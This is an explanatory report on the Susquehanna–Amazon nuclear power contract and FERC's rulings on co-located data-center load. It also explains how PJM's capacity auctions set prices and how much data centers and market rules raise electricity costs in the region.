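# The Susquehanna–Amazon power deal and electricity costs in the PJM region

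## The Susquehanna deal and how PJM pays for capacity

The Susquehanna–Amazon power deal is a long-term contract under which Talen Energy, a Houston company that owns power plants, supplies electricity from the Susquehanna nuclear plant in northeastern Pennsylvania to data centers that Amazon is building next to the plant. Under the original terms of March 2024, the power did not cross the public grid. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate transmission and wholesale power markets, refused to let the companies expand that arrangement. In June 2025 they replaced it with a contract twice the size that delivers the power over the public grid.

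The Susquehanna–Amazon power contract became a regional dispute because the plant and the neighboring campus are both in the territory of PJM, the company that runs the power grid and wholesale electricity markets in all or part of 13 eastern states and the District of Columbia. More than 67 million people live there, according to Talen Energy's *Form 10-K*, its annual filing for 2025. PJM pays power plants for capacity, which is a commitment to be available to produce power when the region needs it. The price of capacity rose about ninefold in July 2024, four months after the campus sale.

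### The campus and the first 300 megawatts

Susquehanna has two reactors of 1,260 megawatts (MW) each, or 2,520 MW together. Talen owns 90% of the plant and Allegheny Electric, a cooperative, owns the rest, according to World Nuclear News' *Regulator rejects amended Susquehanna power agreement*. S&P Global (2024) reports that a Talen affiliate sold the neighboring data-center campus to Amazon Web Services for $650 million in March 2024. The sale came with a power contract under which Amazon's minimum purchases would rise in steps of 120 MW to 960 MW, about 38% of the plant's output, with a one-time option for Amazon to stop at 480 MW.

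Engineers call a customer in this position co-located load, meaning a large user connected on the power plant's side of the point where the plant meets the grid. The connection depends on the plant's interconnection agreement, a contract among PJM, the generator and the local transmission owner, here PPL Electric Utilities. Talen was working on that contract well before the sale. In 2021 PJM agreed to study the effect of connecting large data centers to the plant, and in March 2023 FERC accepted an amended agreement that allowed 150 MW of co-located load for each reactor, 300 MW in all. Susquehanna had to install equipment to keep grid power from reaching the campus and to disconnect the campus if the plant's own output failed.

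The plant also had to give up capacity rights, the megawatts a plant may sell as capacity at its grid connection. A further amendment, which FERC accepted in May 2024, cut one reactor's rights by 148 MW to account for the campus and each reactor's rights by 13 MW for performance reasons. That left the reactors with 1,099 MW and 1,247 MW. Nobody contested either amendment. So the plant had already begun to withdraw a small amount of capacity from PJM's market before the dispute started.

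### What FERC rejected, and why

On June 3, 2024, PJM asked FERC to approve a new version of the agreement that raised the limit from 300 MW to 480 MW. PJM had studied the change and found no material effect on the transmission system up to that level. A load above 480 MW would overload parts of the grid unless someone paid for upgrades, so Amazon could not yet receive the full 960 MW in its contract.

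The new version also contained terms that PJM's standard agreement lacks. If the reactor serving the campus shut down, the other reactor could supply it only with PJM's advance permission, and in some conditions only after Susquehanna had bought replacement capacity. PPL wanted rules of this kind. One reactor had shut down unexpectedly in November 2023, and the campus drew grid power for several hours, which the design was supposed to prevent. Susquehanna paid for the service and added protective equipment. Under another clause, the campus did not count as "Network Load", PJM's term for demand that pays for ordinary transmission service. Exelon and American Electric Power, two large utilities, protested that the campus would use the grid without paying for it and leave other customers with the cost.

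FERC rejected the request on November 1, 2024, by two votes to one, with two of the five commissioners not taking part. It ruled on the narrow ground that PJM had not justified departing from the standard interconnection agreement. A grid operator that wants different terms must meet a high burden by showing that the changes are necessary because of specific reliability concerns, novel legal issues or other unique factors. PJM argued that a data center attached to an existing nuclear plant was the first of its kind. In FERC's *Order Rejecting Amendments to Interconnection Service Agreement* (2024), the majority replied that several of the special terms mirrored PJM's general guidance for co-located load, and that other companies wanted similar arrangements, so PJM had not shown that this project in particular needed the changes.

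The majority acknowledged that the filing "leaves multiple important questions unresolved" and declined to take them up. FERC did not decide whether the campus would use grid services without paying or whether the deal would raise anyone's bill, though people on both sides have treated the ruling as a verdict on those points. The ruling also left the existing permission for 300 MW in place, so Amazon could continue building the first phases of the campus.

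Willie Phillips, then FERC's chairman, dissented. He argued that a first-of-its-kind connection justified special terms, and he called the rejection a step backward for reliability and national security. Mark Christie, who voted with the majority, wrote separately that PJM could try again with a better record, and that approval on the existing record would have set a precedent with huge consequences for reliability and consumer costs.

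Susquehanna asked FERC to reconsider, arguing that the majority had adopted a stricter test of uniqueness without saying so. On April 10, 2025, the same three commissioners split the same way, and FERC upheld the rejection. According to the Troutman Energy Report, FERC replied that it had always treated uniqueness as essential to the "necessary" standard. At the request of the power producer Vistra, it clarified that the rejection did not bar other companies from filing special agreements for co-located load. By then FERC had opened a separate proceeding on the general rules for such arrangements.

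### The move onto the grid

Talen had meanwhile sued in the Fifth Circuit Court of Appeals on January 16, 2025, as Tomich reported in *Talen Energy sues over FERC’s rejection of nuclear-powered data center* (2025). The company changed the deal before the court ruled.

The contract that Talen Energy (2025) announced on June 11, 2025, covers up to 1,920 MW through 2042, with options to extend. Deliveries will increase over time and should reach the full volume, about three quarters of what the plant can produce, no later than 2032. The contract changes both the amount of power Amazon buys and how it is delivered. Susquehanna will send its output to the PJM grid, Talen will act as Amazon's retail supplier, and PPL will deliver the power and charge for transmission. This grid-connected, or "front of the meter," arrangement removes the objection that the campus escapes transmission charges.

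In a later shareholder letter, Talen Energy valued the contract at roughly $18 billion over 17 years. If Amazon took the full 1,920 MW in every hour of that period, it would pay about $63 per megawatt-hour. Deliveries start lower, so the true average should be higher. Talen gives the plant's all-in cost in 2025 as about $27 per megawatt-hour, and the average daytime wholesale price in PPL's area that year as $47.40. The comparison is loose because the contract may pay for more than energy, but it suggests why Talen wanted Amazon's business enough to give up the direct connection.

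The new contract also weakened Talen's lawsuit. Talen still argued in August 2025 that FERC had misapplied its own test. FERC replied in an October brief that the case was moot because Talen had "already contracted to abandon" the disputed arrangement (quoted in Bloomberg Law, *Updated Amazon Nuclear Power Deal Moots Lawsuit, FERC Argues*, 2025). The case moved to the Third Circuit in November, and Talen dropped it in January 2026 before any court had ruled on whether FERC was right.

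Moving the campus onto the grid added it to PJM's demand forecast. It also led PJM to ask FERC in October 2025 to restore the 148 MW of capacity rights that Susquehanna had surrendered. FERC agreed in time for the plant to offer that capacity in the December 2025 auction for 2027/28.

The physical switch is slower. Talen first expected to make it in spring 2026, during a refueling outage. In its February 2026 annual filing, Talen said the switch would begin that spring, once PPL's grid was ready, and finish in spring 2027. On that schedule, the campus was still partway through the switch in December 2026.

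### How the capacity auction works

A power plant earns money for energy, the electricity it produces hour by hour, and separately for capacity, its availability to produce electricity when needed. It can collect capacity payments even for hours when it stands idle. PJM buys most capacity in one main auction for each delivery year, which runs from June to May. It normally holds the auction more than three years ahead to leave time to build new plants. It held the 2028/29 auction in July 2026, only about 23 months ahead, because it was catching up after delays. This section uses that auction's figures, from PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026), to explain each step of the process.

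PJM starts with its load forecast, a projection of peak demand. For 2028/29, the published figures imply a peak of about 166,000 MW. PJM then adds a 20% reserve margin, which it calculates will limit shortages that force power cuts to about one day in ten years. The total is roughly 199,000 MW of installed capacity.

Power plants can't always produce their maximum output. Turbines break, gas supplies fail in deep cold, and solar panels produce nothing after dark. PJM therefore counts each plant at its accredited capacity, which is its maximum output reduced for how reliably it should perform when the system is under stress. Averaged over the whole fleet, 100 MW of installed capacity counts as about 78 MW. Applying that discount to 199,000 MW gives the reliability requirement of 156,013 MW of accredited capacity, which is why the requirement is lower than peak demand. Some utilities meet their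 share with their own plants, outside the auction, and PJM buys capacity for the rest.

PJM uses a demand curve, which slopes down around the requirement, to set how much capacity it will buy at each price. If supply falls short, PJM will pay a high price for another megawatt. If supply exceeds the requirement, PJM will pay less for each additional megawatt, and nothing once the excess reaches a few percent. The slope keeps the price from jumping between zero and the maximum each time supply crosses the requirement.

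Owners then offer their plants at the lowest price they would accept. PJM limits offers from existing plants when it finds that a few large sellers could otherwise push up the price, as it did in July 2026. It ranks the offers from lowest to highest price and accepts them in order until supply meets the demand curve. Every accepted plant receives the price at that point, including those offered at almost nothing. A district that cannot import enough power may clear at a higher price than the rest of the region, but none did in July 2026. In that auction, PJM bought 138,318 MW at $325 per MW-day, or $16.4 billion over the year. This was the highest price allowed under a temporary price collar that has applied since the 2026/27 delivery year.

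### Why a small shortage moves the price so much

Most owners of existing plants will accept a low capacity price because the plants are already built and they expect to earn money from energy as well. The supply curve is therefore nearly flat for a long stretch before it rises sharply. When there is plenty of spare capacity, the demand curve crosses the flat part, so if a plant is removed, the next one in line costs only slightly more.

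When PJM has accepted nearly every offer, it has no next plant to turn to if supply falls, so the price rises along a steep demand curve. Suppose, with round numbers, that PJM would pay $400 per MW-day at 1% below the requirement and nothing at 5% above it. Each percentage point of lost supply then adds about $67 per MW-day to the price. In a market of 135,000 MW, one percentage point is 1,350 MW, not much more than one Susquehanna reactor. Every accepted plant receives the same price, so each extra $10 per MW-day costs buyers about $490 million a year.

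Two actual auctions show the same pattern. In the December 2022 auction for 2024/25, PJM secured a reserve margin of 20.4% against a target of 17.7%, at a price of $28.92 per MW-day. In the July 2024 auction for 2025/26, it secured 18.5% against a target of 17.8%, at $269.92 per MW-day. The price rose steeply as the surplus over the target shrank by two percentage points. PJM also changed how it accredits plants between the two auctions, so the smaller surplus may not account for the whole increase.

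High capacity prices should attract new plants, which would then lower prices. This takes years, and so far little new supply has appeared. In the July 2026 auction, new plants and improvements to existing ones supplied 525 MW, less than half a percent of what PJM bought.

### From the auction to a household bill

Electricity suppliers pay for capacity according to how much their customers use when the whole system is at its peak. A household running air conditioning and a few appliances might draw 3 kilowatts, or 0.003 MW, at that moment. At a capacity price of $28.92 per MW-day, it accounts for 0.003 × 28.92 × 30.4, or about $2.64, of its supplier's capacity costs in an average month of 30.4 days. At $269.92, it accounts for about $24.62, an increase of about $22 a month for the same use.

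Those figures leave out the reserve adjustment, which converts a megawatt of peak demand into the accredited capacity a supplier must buy for it. The ratio for 2028/29 is 0.94, so the household's share at $325 is $27.88 a month rather than $29.66.

Few households will see exactly these amounts on their bills. A utility that owns power plants both pays and receives the auction price, and a supplier with a long-term fixed-price contract has already locked in its cost. For this reason, PJM warns that the $16.4 billion is not the total cost to customers. Price changes can also take time to reach bills. The price set in the July 2024 auction took effect on June 1, 2025, and many utilities buy power through overlapping contracts that last a year or more, so their customers see a jump in the auction price in stages. Someone on a fixed-rate plan may see no change until the plan comes up for renewal.

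## Whether taking nuclear output off the grid raises other customers' bills

Opponents of the Susquehanna arrangement said it would cost other customers money by making capacity scarcer, letting the campus avoid paying for the grid, and leaving the region to supply backup power when a reactor stopped. People tend to call all three a "cost shift", but the claims depend on different facts, so one can be true even if another is false.

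### Scarcity

The Market Monitor, Monitoring Analytics, an independent firm that watches PJM's markets for abuse and design flaws, gave the broadest warning. In a filing that FERC summarized in its November 2024 order, the firm said that if every nuclear plant in PJM made a similar deal, energy prices would rise because PJM would have to replace cheap nuclear energy with power from costlier plants. It said capacity prices would also rise because owners would offer less capacity at auction, and emissions would rise because the replacement plants would burn fuel. Exelon and American Electric Power (AEP), the two utilities that protested the deal, added that replacement capacity would take years to develop.

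Schatzki and Cavicchi, economists who gave evidence for Susquehanna, replied that a data center's effect on market prices does not depend on where it connects. If a company is going to build and run the data center anyway, the region has to meet the same extra demand with the same power plants.

Data centers running at full power during the system peak tighten PJM's capacity market by nearly the same amount whether they connect to the grid or directly to the reactor. If they connect to the grid, PJM has to secure capacity for them, including reserves. For 2028/29, PJM requires 0.9401 MW of accredited capacity for each megawatt of peak demand, so 480 MW of data centers would raise the reliability requirement by 451 MW. If they connect to the reactor instead, the plant withdraws 480 MW from the auction. PJM's *ELCC Class Ratings for the 2028/2029 Base Residual Auction*, which lists accreditation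 rates by type of plant, puts nuclear at 96%, so the auction loses 461 MW of accredited capacity. The direct connection tightens the market by about 10 MW more, or 2%.

Suppose again that each percentage point of lost supply, or 1,350 MW, adds $67 per MW-day to the capacity price. Connecting the data centers through the grid then raises the price by about $22.30 per MW-day, and connecting them directly to the plant raises it by about $22.80. Either way, capacity buyers pay roughly $1.1 billion more a year, most of it to the owners of existing plants. Neither connection would have changed the price in the July 2026 auction, because it had already reached the cap. PJM ended that auction 6,831 MW short of its reliability requirement, and another 480 MW of data centers would have increased the shortfall by about the same amount with either type of connection.

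So the Market Monitor and the economists can both be right. Nuclear plants provide about a fifth of the capacity PJM secures, and it would take about 32,000 MW of data centers to use all of their output. That much new demand would raise prices whether the data centers drew power directly from the plants or from the grid. The Market Monitor in effect compared data centers taking all the nuclear output with a region without those data centers, while the economists compared it with a region that had them on the grid.

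The 480 MW comparison assumes that the campus uses all the capacity the plant gives up. Under the terms PJM proposed in 2024, Susquehanna would not automatically have recovered its capacity rights if the campus drew less power than planned. The auction would then have lost more capacity than the campus used.

#### Would the data center have come anyway?

A bigger weakness in the economists' reply is the word "anyway", because co-location may bring a large load online sooner than ordinary grid service would. FERC wrote in its *Order on Show Cause Proceeding, Directing Compliance Filings, Establishing Paper Hearing* (2025) that the evidence pointed to delays in getting ordinary grid service as a key reason for co-location. The commissioners had earlier acknowledged that any large load raises similar concerns about prices, but they worried about how quickly a co-located load can appear. Susquehanna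 promoted this speed, telling FERC that customers who arrange their own supply "avoid lengthy interconnection delays and high transmission upgrade costs", as Utility Dive reported.

That argument is hard to reconcile with the claim that the connection does not affect prices. If a direct connection saves years of waiting, the demand would have arrived later without it, and other customers would have paid lower prices in the meantime. Using the round numbers above, each year of delay for 480 MW would save capacity buyers about $1.1 billion, provided the price was free to move.

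Whether the load would have come to PJM at all is harder to judge. If the ready-made nuclear connection was what attracted Amazon, the deal brought demand to PJM that another region would otherwise have had to meet. Amazon's later conduct is evidence against this, because after FERC blocked the expansion, the company stayed at the site, accepted delivery over the grid and doubled its purchase. But by then it owned a $650 million campus with permission for 300 MW, so its decision in 2025 is a poor guide to what it would have done without the original offer. Amazon would plausibly have built in PJM anyway, but it is doubtful that it would have built as soon.

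#### How much nuclear capacity has left

Very little nuclear capacity has left the auctions. The 148 MW of rights that Susquehanna gave up equals about 142 MW of accredited capacity at the 2028/29 rate, or about half a percent of the accredited capacity that nuclear plants across PJM committed for that year. Their total commitment stayed between 30,549 MW and 30,678 MW from 2025/26 through 2028/29.

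The cut came two months before the July 2024 auction, when the price rose by $241 per MW-day. With the same round numbers, losing 142 MW adds about $7 to the price. Direct sales of nuclear power could therefore explain only a small part of the increase, and the Market Monitor's scenario remains hypothetical.

Some opponents made a separate argument about fairness. The Northern Virginia Electric Cooperative told FERC that customers had paid for many nuclear plants, and carried the construction risk, when regulators set rates to cover the plants' costs. The cooperative thought it was wrong to dedicate those plants to one private buyer now. Constellation, a large owner of nuclear plants, answered that customers had paid for electricity service and never owned the plants. This dispute is about who deserves the plants' value, and resolving it either way would not change how taking 480 MW off the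 grid affects prices.

### Transmission charges

Exelon and AEP told FERC that a 480 MW campus could shift up to $140 million a year onto other customers. Their witnesses assumed the campus would use 98% of its maximum demand on average. They priced that use at LP-5, a PPL retail rate for large customers, and counted transmission, distribution, PPL's surcharges, some PJM services and taxes. The campus would use about 4.1 million megawatt-hours a year (480 × 0.98 × 8,760), so the $140 million estimate works out to about $34 per megawatt-hour.

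This figure is what PPL would have billed an ordinary customer of the same size. Susquehanna called the calculation "not worth the digital bandwidth it takes to transmit it", replying that it measured revenue PPL would forgo and that no cost would move to anyone else. PPL had built nothing to deliver power to the campus, so it had no such spending to recover from other customers. The campus and the plant were paying for their own connection.

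The reply is right about new costs, but most grid charges pay for lines and substations that already exist. Transmission owners divide the yearly cost among customers according to their demand when the local system peaks, so everyone else's share falls when a large customer joins. With the campus off the grid, other customers would have paid no more than if Amazon had never come, but they would have missed a reduction they could have had if Amazon had connected.

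That reduction would probably have been smaller than $140 million. Connecting a data center to the grid can require new lines, and Constellation argued that other customers pay most of that cost. PPL also said that Exelon and AEP had overstated the likely effect. Exelon and AEP pointed out that their critics had offered no estimate of their own. FERC rejected the deal without holding a hearing, so nobody tested the figure.

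Exelon and AEP had a stronger case on the services the campus would use even if it never drew power from the grid. The campus and the reactors are synchronized with the grid, and a nuclear plant cannot operate without a grid connection. A data center's demand varies from moment to moment, while reactors usually run at a steady output, so other plants must make up the difference. Susquehanna also cannot restart itself after a blackout. Constellation answered that the generator, if anyone, used these services, and that FERC had chosen not to charge generators for them.

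In its July 2024 answer to the protest, PJM said that "not Network Load" meant only that nobody had signed the campus up for ordinary transmission service. The agreement left open the possibility of a later charge on loads synchronized with the grid. PJM's members had already spent almost two years, in 2022 and 2023, trying to agree on whether there should be one.

Both sides had a financial interest in the outcome. Exelon and AEP own regulated utilities, which earn a return on the lines they build, and Constellation accused them of opposing the deal for that reason. Constellation and Vistra wanted to be able to sell their plants' output directly to data centers. PPL's evidence is more useful because PPL disputed the estimate even though it would have collected the LP-5 revenue. However, PPL was also a party to the agreement it was defending.

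### Backup power

During the November 2023 outage, the campus should have drawn power from the second reactor, but it drew from the grid instead. PPL said this worried it because a load that grid operators could not normally see could appear without warning, drawing power through the stopped reactor's equipment.

The direct cost to other customers was probably small because Susquehanna paid for the grid service. Susquehanna later added equipment that sends duplicate signals to a breaker if the plant's supply to the campus fails. The breaker then opens and cuts the campus off from the grid. Herling, a former PJM transmission planner who gave evidence for Constellation, said the two sets of protective equipment were so unlikely to fail together that planners need not treat it as an ordinary risk. PJM told FERC that it had seen such schemes fail.

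Exelon and AEP also objected to using the second reactor as backup. Suppose the first reactor sends 480 MW to the campus and 780 MW to the grid, while the second sends all of its 1,260 MW to the grid. If the first reactor fails and the campus switches to its own generators, the grid loses 780 MW. If the campus switches to the second reactor instead, the grid loses 1,260 MW, the same as if the campus were an ordinary grid customer.

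Other customers already pay the second reactor for capacity. Exelon and AEP asked whether Susquehanna could collect that payment and also charge Amazon for backup. PJM's proposed terms on permission and replacement capacity addressed much of this and also prohibited automatic switching, but Exelon and AEP doubted that Susquehanna could find replacement capacity quickly enough. The Market Monitor said the need for such detailed rules showed that the campus could not be isolated from the grid. FERC rejected the proposal, which left the older agreement in force without the new terms, an outcome PPL had warned against.

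### What the move onto the grid changes

Under the June 2025 contract, the campus will help pay for existing lines as other large customers do, which answers the objection about transmission charges. The grid will also supply backup power as an ordinary service when a reactor is down, and Amazon's supplier will pay for the capacity that covers the campus's demand.

The new contract does not make capacity less scarce, because it returns Susquehanna's nuclear capacity to the auction but also requires PJM to count the campus's demand. At the full 1,920 MW, that demand would add about 1,805 MW to the reliability requirement, using the 2028/29 factor. Withdrawing 1,920 MW of nuclear capacity would have removed about 1,843 MW of supply. The 1,805 MW is about a quarter of the shortfall in the July 2026 auction, although deliveries may not reach that level until 2032. Because the new contract is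 twice the size of the old one, it could put more pressure on capacity prices than the arrangement FERC refused to expand.

### FERC's rules for co-located load

FERC ruled in its separate case on co-located load on December 18, 2025. It found PJM's rules unjust and unreasonable because they did not make clear what service a co-located load must take or pay for. In future, someone must take transmission service on behalf of every such load. A plant owner who refuses can disconnect from PJM altogether, which a nuclear plant cannot do. FERC set out four options:

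| Service | Right to draw grid power | Transmission charge | Capacity charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network service | At any time, up to full demand | On full demand | On full demand |
| Interim service, until grid upgrades are finished | When PJM can supply it reliably | Full network rate | None |
| Firm contract demand | At any time, up to a contracted amount | On the contracted amount | On the contracted amount |
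| Non-firm contract demand | By reservation, when the grid has room | On the amount reserved, which can be zero | None |

Under every option, the customer pays for two services based on its full demand, even if it draws no power from the grid. These are regulation, the moment-to-moment balancing that keeps the grid's frequency steady, and black start, the ability of certain plants to restart the system after a blackout. FERC accepted the utilities' argument on these services and rejected the claim that an isolated load uses nothing.

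FERC did not accept that every co-located load should pay for the whole network. It reasoned that charging for full service would be unfair to customers who limit how much power they draw from the grid, and could lead to unneeded lines. A campus like the original Susquehanna project, which was meant never to use grid power, could reserve zero megawatts and pay only for regulation and black start, so most of the $140 million would still go uncollected.

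The owner of an existing plant must also pay for any grid upgrades that the change requires, and cannot withdraw capacity to serve a data center until those upgrades are in service. The upgrades protect the local grid but do not replace the lost generation. On the wider shortage, FERC told PJM to report by January 19, 2026, on its efforts to add power plants and improve its load forecasts.

Older PJM rules let suppliers subtract on-site generation from a customer's demand when calculating network charges. PJM said it had designed those rules for customers such as a warehouse with solar panels, but a large data center could use them to avoid charges while still relying on the grid if its generator failed. FERC also told PJM to limit the practice to smaller loads, with a three-year transition and exemptions for some existing contracts.

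FERC and PJM spent the first half of 2026 turning the decision into detailed rules. In its *Order on Compliance and Directing Further Compliance* (2026), issued on April 16, FERC accepted changes that clarified how new plants could connect to serve data centers but rejected PJM's attempt to change the definition of co-located load, according to the law firm Van Ness Feldman.

FERC issued the main decision on charges on June 18 in its *Order on Rehearing, Clarification, Compliance Filing, and Paper Hearing* (2026). It upheld most of the December ruling and set certain rates and terms for the new services. It accepted only part of PJM's proposed rules and gave PJM and the transmission owners until August 17 to file revisions.

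FERC put off deciding whether loads that take little or no transmission service should pay an extra "grid reliance" charge. According to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Addresses Arguments on Rehearing and Requires Additional PJM Tariff Revisions* (2026), Commissioner Judy Chang supported waiting for experience with the new services. She warned that such loads could still shift costs to other customers and said she was prepared to act if they did.

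## How much of the price rise comes from data centers

Susquehanna gave up too little capacity to explain the jump in prices, but data centers across PJM added far more demand than the Amazon campus alone. The Market Monitor estimates that data centers account for $29.4 billion, or 46%, of the $63.6 billion in charges from the last four capacity auctions. Other analysts blame PJM's rules for many of the same charges, as the Market Monitor did in 2024.

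### Auction results

PJM gives these figures for the five most recent auctions:

| Delivery year | Auction held | Price per MW-day | Total value | Reserve margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | December 2022 | $28.92 | $2.2 billion | 20.4% |
| 2025/26 | July 2024 | $269.92 | $14.7 billion | 18.5% |
| 2026/27 | July 2025 | $329.17 | $16.1 billion | 18.9% |
| 2027/28 | December 2025 | $333.44 | $16.4 billion | 14.9% |
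| 2028/29 | July 2026 | $325.00 | $16.4 billion | 14.7% |

These prices applied to most of the region. In July 2024, prices were higher in two zones that could not import enough power, at $466.35 around Baltimore and $444.26 in Dominion's zone, which includes Northern Virginia's data centers.

The ninefold increase also overstates the rise in some places. Susquehanna's area had already paid $49.49 for 2024/25, according to PJM's *2025/2026 Base Residual Auction Report* (2024), so its price rose to about five and a half times that level. The auction's total value grew partly because Dominion's zone, which had met its needs outside the auction, returned for 2025/26, adding its customers' demand.

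### Why the price jumped in July 2024

Between the two auctions, PJM's forecast of peak demand rose by 3,243 MW. Retirements and other losses cut the region's installed capacity by 6,524 MW. PJM also raised its target reserve margin from 14.7% to 17.8%, so the surplus over the target shrank from 5.7 percentage points to 0.7. PJM's 2026 report instead lists a target of 17.7% for 2024/25, which implies a drop of only two points. Almost all the capacity offered in July 2024 was sold, with only 21 MW of year-round capacity left over.

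PJM changed its accreditation method at the same time. The old method used each conventional plant's average rate of unexpected outages. The new one estimates how much a plant will contribute in the hours when shortages are most likely, which are mostly in winter. Joseph Bowring, who heads Monitoring Analytics, the Market Monitor, estimated that the switch added $4.4 billion to the cost of the auction (*Testimony of Joseph E. Bowring*, 2024).

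PJM's *2027/2028 Base Residual Auction Reserve Target Shortfall Report* (2026) estimates that the new method and related rules reduced supply by about 2,600 MW, which it calls a small part of the decline. But with the round numbers used earlier, losing 2,600 MW adds about $130 per MW-day to the price, or more than $6 billion a year in total.

Bowring also blamed two other rules. One exempted owners of wind, solar, hydroelectric and storage plants from having to offer their capacity, and he estimated that those who stayed out added $4.1 billion. The other limited the accreditation of gas plants to their summer output, although they can produce more in cold air. He estimated that this added between $2.7 billion and $8.0 billion, depending on how much a winter rating would have lowered the reserve requirement.

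PJM (2024) replied that adopting the Market Monitor's earlier recommendations would have raised the cost of the auction from $14.7 billion to $20.8 billion. This is a fair point about the Monitor's consistency, but it does not show that the Monitor's new estimates are wrong.

### Brandon Shores and Wagner

Bowring also made an estimate involving Brandon Shores and Wagner, two aging fossil-fuel plants near Baltimore that belonged to Talen, the seller in the Susquehanna deal. Talen planned to close them, but the local grid needed them until new transmission lines were ready. So they were to stay open under must-run contracts, which pay a plant to keep operating past its planned retirement.

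The plants did not have to offer capacity in the July 2024 auction and did not. PJM still counted on them when it calculated how much power the Baltimore area would have to import. Bowring called this inconsistent, because PJM treated the plants as a source of reliability but left them out of the supply that set the price. Customers would pay to keep the plants open and also pay a capacity price set without counting them.

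Bowring reran the auction with the plants included at a price of zero. PJM would have bought about 1,441 MW more capacity, and the total cost would have fallen by $4.3 billion, to $10.4 billion.

Public Citizen, the Sierra Club and other consumer and environmental groups complained to FERC in September 2024 that customers were paying twice. PJM then proposed to count such plants as supply, and FERC approved the change in February 2025. PJM now enters certain must-run plants in the auction at $0 and credits the revenue to the customers who pay for them, according to its *2027/2028 Base Residual Auction Report* (2025). Capacity offered in the Baltimore zone rose from 613 MW in July 2024 to 2,218 MW in December 2025. A Maryland notice, *Data center power demands drive record power auction prices*, predicted that some Baltimore customers could see slightly lower bills in 2026/27 after credits,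 despite the record regional price.

The regional price still reached the cap in July 2025, after FERC had approved the change. Leaving out the must-run plants can therefore explain part of the 2024 jump but not the high prices since.

Talen's other plants also earned more from the higher price, whatever caused it. Susquehanna's capacity revenue can be roughly estimated from its size. After the 2024 cut, the plant had capacity rights of 2,346 MW. At 96% accreditation, Talen's 90% share comes to about 2,027 MW, worth roughly $200 million at the 2025/26 price and $37 million at the local price a year earlier. With the lost 148 MW restored, the share would bring in about $262 million in 2027/28. If leaving out Brandon Shores and Wagner raised Susquehanna's revenue by the same proportion as the auction total, their omission was worth nearly $60 million to Talen in 2025/26.

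### Rerunning the auctions without data centers

Monitoring Analytics, the Market Monitor, changed its emphasis within a year. In August 2024 it wrote that the extreme prices "were not primarily a result of the fundamentals", meaning supply and demand. Its *Market Monitor Report* (2025) called growth in data-center demand "the primary reason" for the tight market and high prices.

To estimate the effect, the firm removes existing and forecast data centers from PJM's load forecast, reruns the auction with everything else unchanged, and compares the revenue. The table shows its estimates and the data-center demand it found in each forecast, as given in Monitoring Analytics' *Market Monitor Report* (2026).

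| Delivery year | Data centers in the load forecast | Estimated effect | Share of auction value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025/26 | 7,927 MW | $9.3 billion | 64% |
| 2026/27 | 11,993 MW | $7.3 billion | 45% |
| 2027/28 | 17,071 MW | $6.5 billion | 40% |
| 2028/29 | 21,470 MW | $6.3 billion | 38% |

The July 2024 auction is the most informative because no price cap distorted it. The $9.3 billion effect of data centers is about three quarters of the $12.5 billion increase over the previous auction, though Dominion's return to the auction inflates that increase.

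The Market Monitor's estimates for different causes overlap, so the effect of everything else is not limited to the remaining quarter. The separate estimates for data centers, accreditation, exempt plants, must-run plants and summer ratings add up to nearly $25 billion, even with the lowest figure for summer ratings, while the whole auction cost $14.7 billion. They overlap because each rerun removes one cause and leaves the others in place, and removing any one of them moves the market off the steep part of the curve. For example, according to Monitoring Analytics' *Analysis of the 2025/2026 RPM Base Residual Auction Part B* (2024), including the must-run plants would have saved $4.3 billion and including the exempt plants $4.1 billion, but including both would have saved only $5.1 billion.

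No single percentage can divide the price rise between data centers and PJM's rules, because the effect of each depends on the other. If PJM had fixed its rules first, removing data centers would have saved less than $9.3 billion, and fixing the rules would have saved less if data centers had never come.

The reruns also assume that power plant owners would have made the same offers in a region without data centers. Over several years, lower prices would probably have led some owners to close plants and others to cancel new ones, tightening supply again. The Market Monitor accepts part of this, saying in a passage quoted by the trade publication RTO Insider that supply and demand might eventually have become tight anyway, but slowly enough to give the market more time to respond.

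#### What the cap hides

Forecast data-center demand nearly tripled over the four auctions, but its estimated cost fell by a third, mainly because the price cap keeps extra demand from raising the price further.

The Market Monitor estimated that the cap saved buyers $3.2 billion in the July 2025 auction and $9.9 billion in the December 2025 auction, according to Utility Dive. When PJM reran the July 2026 auction without the cap, the price was $554.72 and the total was $13.3 billion higher. Adding these three savings back brings the total for the four auctions to about $90 billion. Data centers would account for roughly $56 billion of that, or 62%, because the totals in the reruns without data centers were well below the capped totals. PJM warns that owners might have made different offers without a cap, so this is only an indication of how much the 46% figure leaves out.

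The price floor has the opposite effect. Without data centers, the July 2026 auction would still cost about $10 billion, more than four times the 2024/25 total. If the Market Monitor kept the floor in its rerun, most of that cost could come from the floor rather than from other serious shortages, because 138,318 MW at the floor price of $175 per MW-day would cost $8.8 billion.

#### From auction charges to power costs

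The auction totals cover only capacity, which is one part of what customers pay for power. In the first half of 2026, wholesale power in PJM cost $114.50 per megawatt-hour, up from $76.16 a year earlier. Energy accounted for about 61% of the increase and capacity for about 34%. Very high energy prices in January contributed heavily.

Utility Dive (2026) reports the Market Monitor's estimate that data centers added $10.48 per megawatt-hour through the capacity market from January to July, or 9% of the wholesale price. The estimate excludes any effect on energy prices or transmission charges. Bowring says data centers raised both, so 9% probably understates their full effect on wholesale costs. The 9% figure is still useful because people can easily mistake the 46% for a share of the electricity bill.

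### Did PJM's modeling cause the increase?

Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *$12B of US ratepayers' money wasted on a modeling mistake*, put most of the blame on PJM. Writing for the research firm SemiAnalysis, they argue that PJM underestimated its existing power plants by about 4,000 MW. They estimate that better modeling would have saved $6.7 billion in the 2025/26 auction and $4.9 billion in the 2026/27 auction.

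They argue that gas plants produce more in cold air, which PJM's summer ratings don't reflect. They also argue that plants have become less likely to fail in winter since Storm Elliott in December 2022, because federal rules now require owners to prepare them for cold weather. PJM's accreditation draws on past performance, so they think it gives too much weight to failures that owners have since taken steps to prevent.

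The $12 billion figure depends on SemiAnalysis's reconstruction of the study PJM uses to set its reserve requirement. The team spent six months on it and published the method in an annex for subscribers. SemiAnalysis also sells access to the model, so it has a financial interest in the claim, though that does not make the result wrong.

The point about cold air has good independent support. The Market Monitor made the same criticism in 2024, and its estimate of $2.7 billion to $8.0 billion for the 2025/26 auction includes SemiAnalysis's $6.7 billion. That range is very wide because changing the ratings of gas plants also changes the reserve requirement and the value of every other type of plant. The savings from winter preparation are harder to judge because they depend on how well plants perform in a future storm. If PJM gave plants too much credit for that preparation, it would buy too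 little capacity for winter storms, when it needs capacity most.

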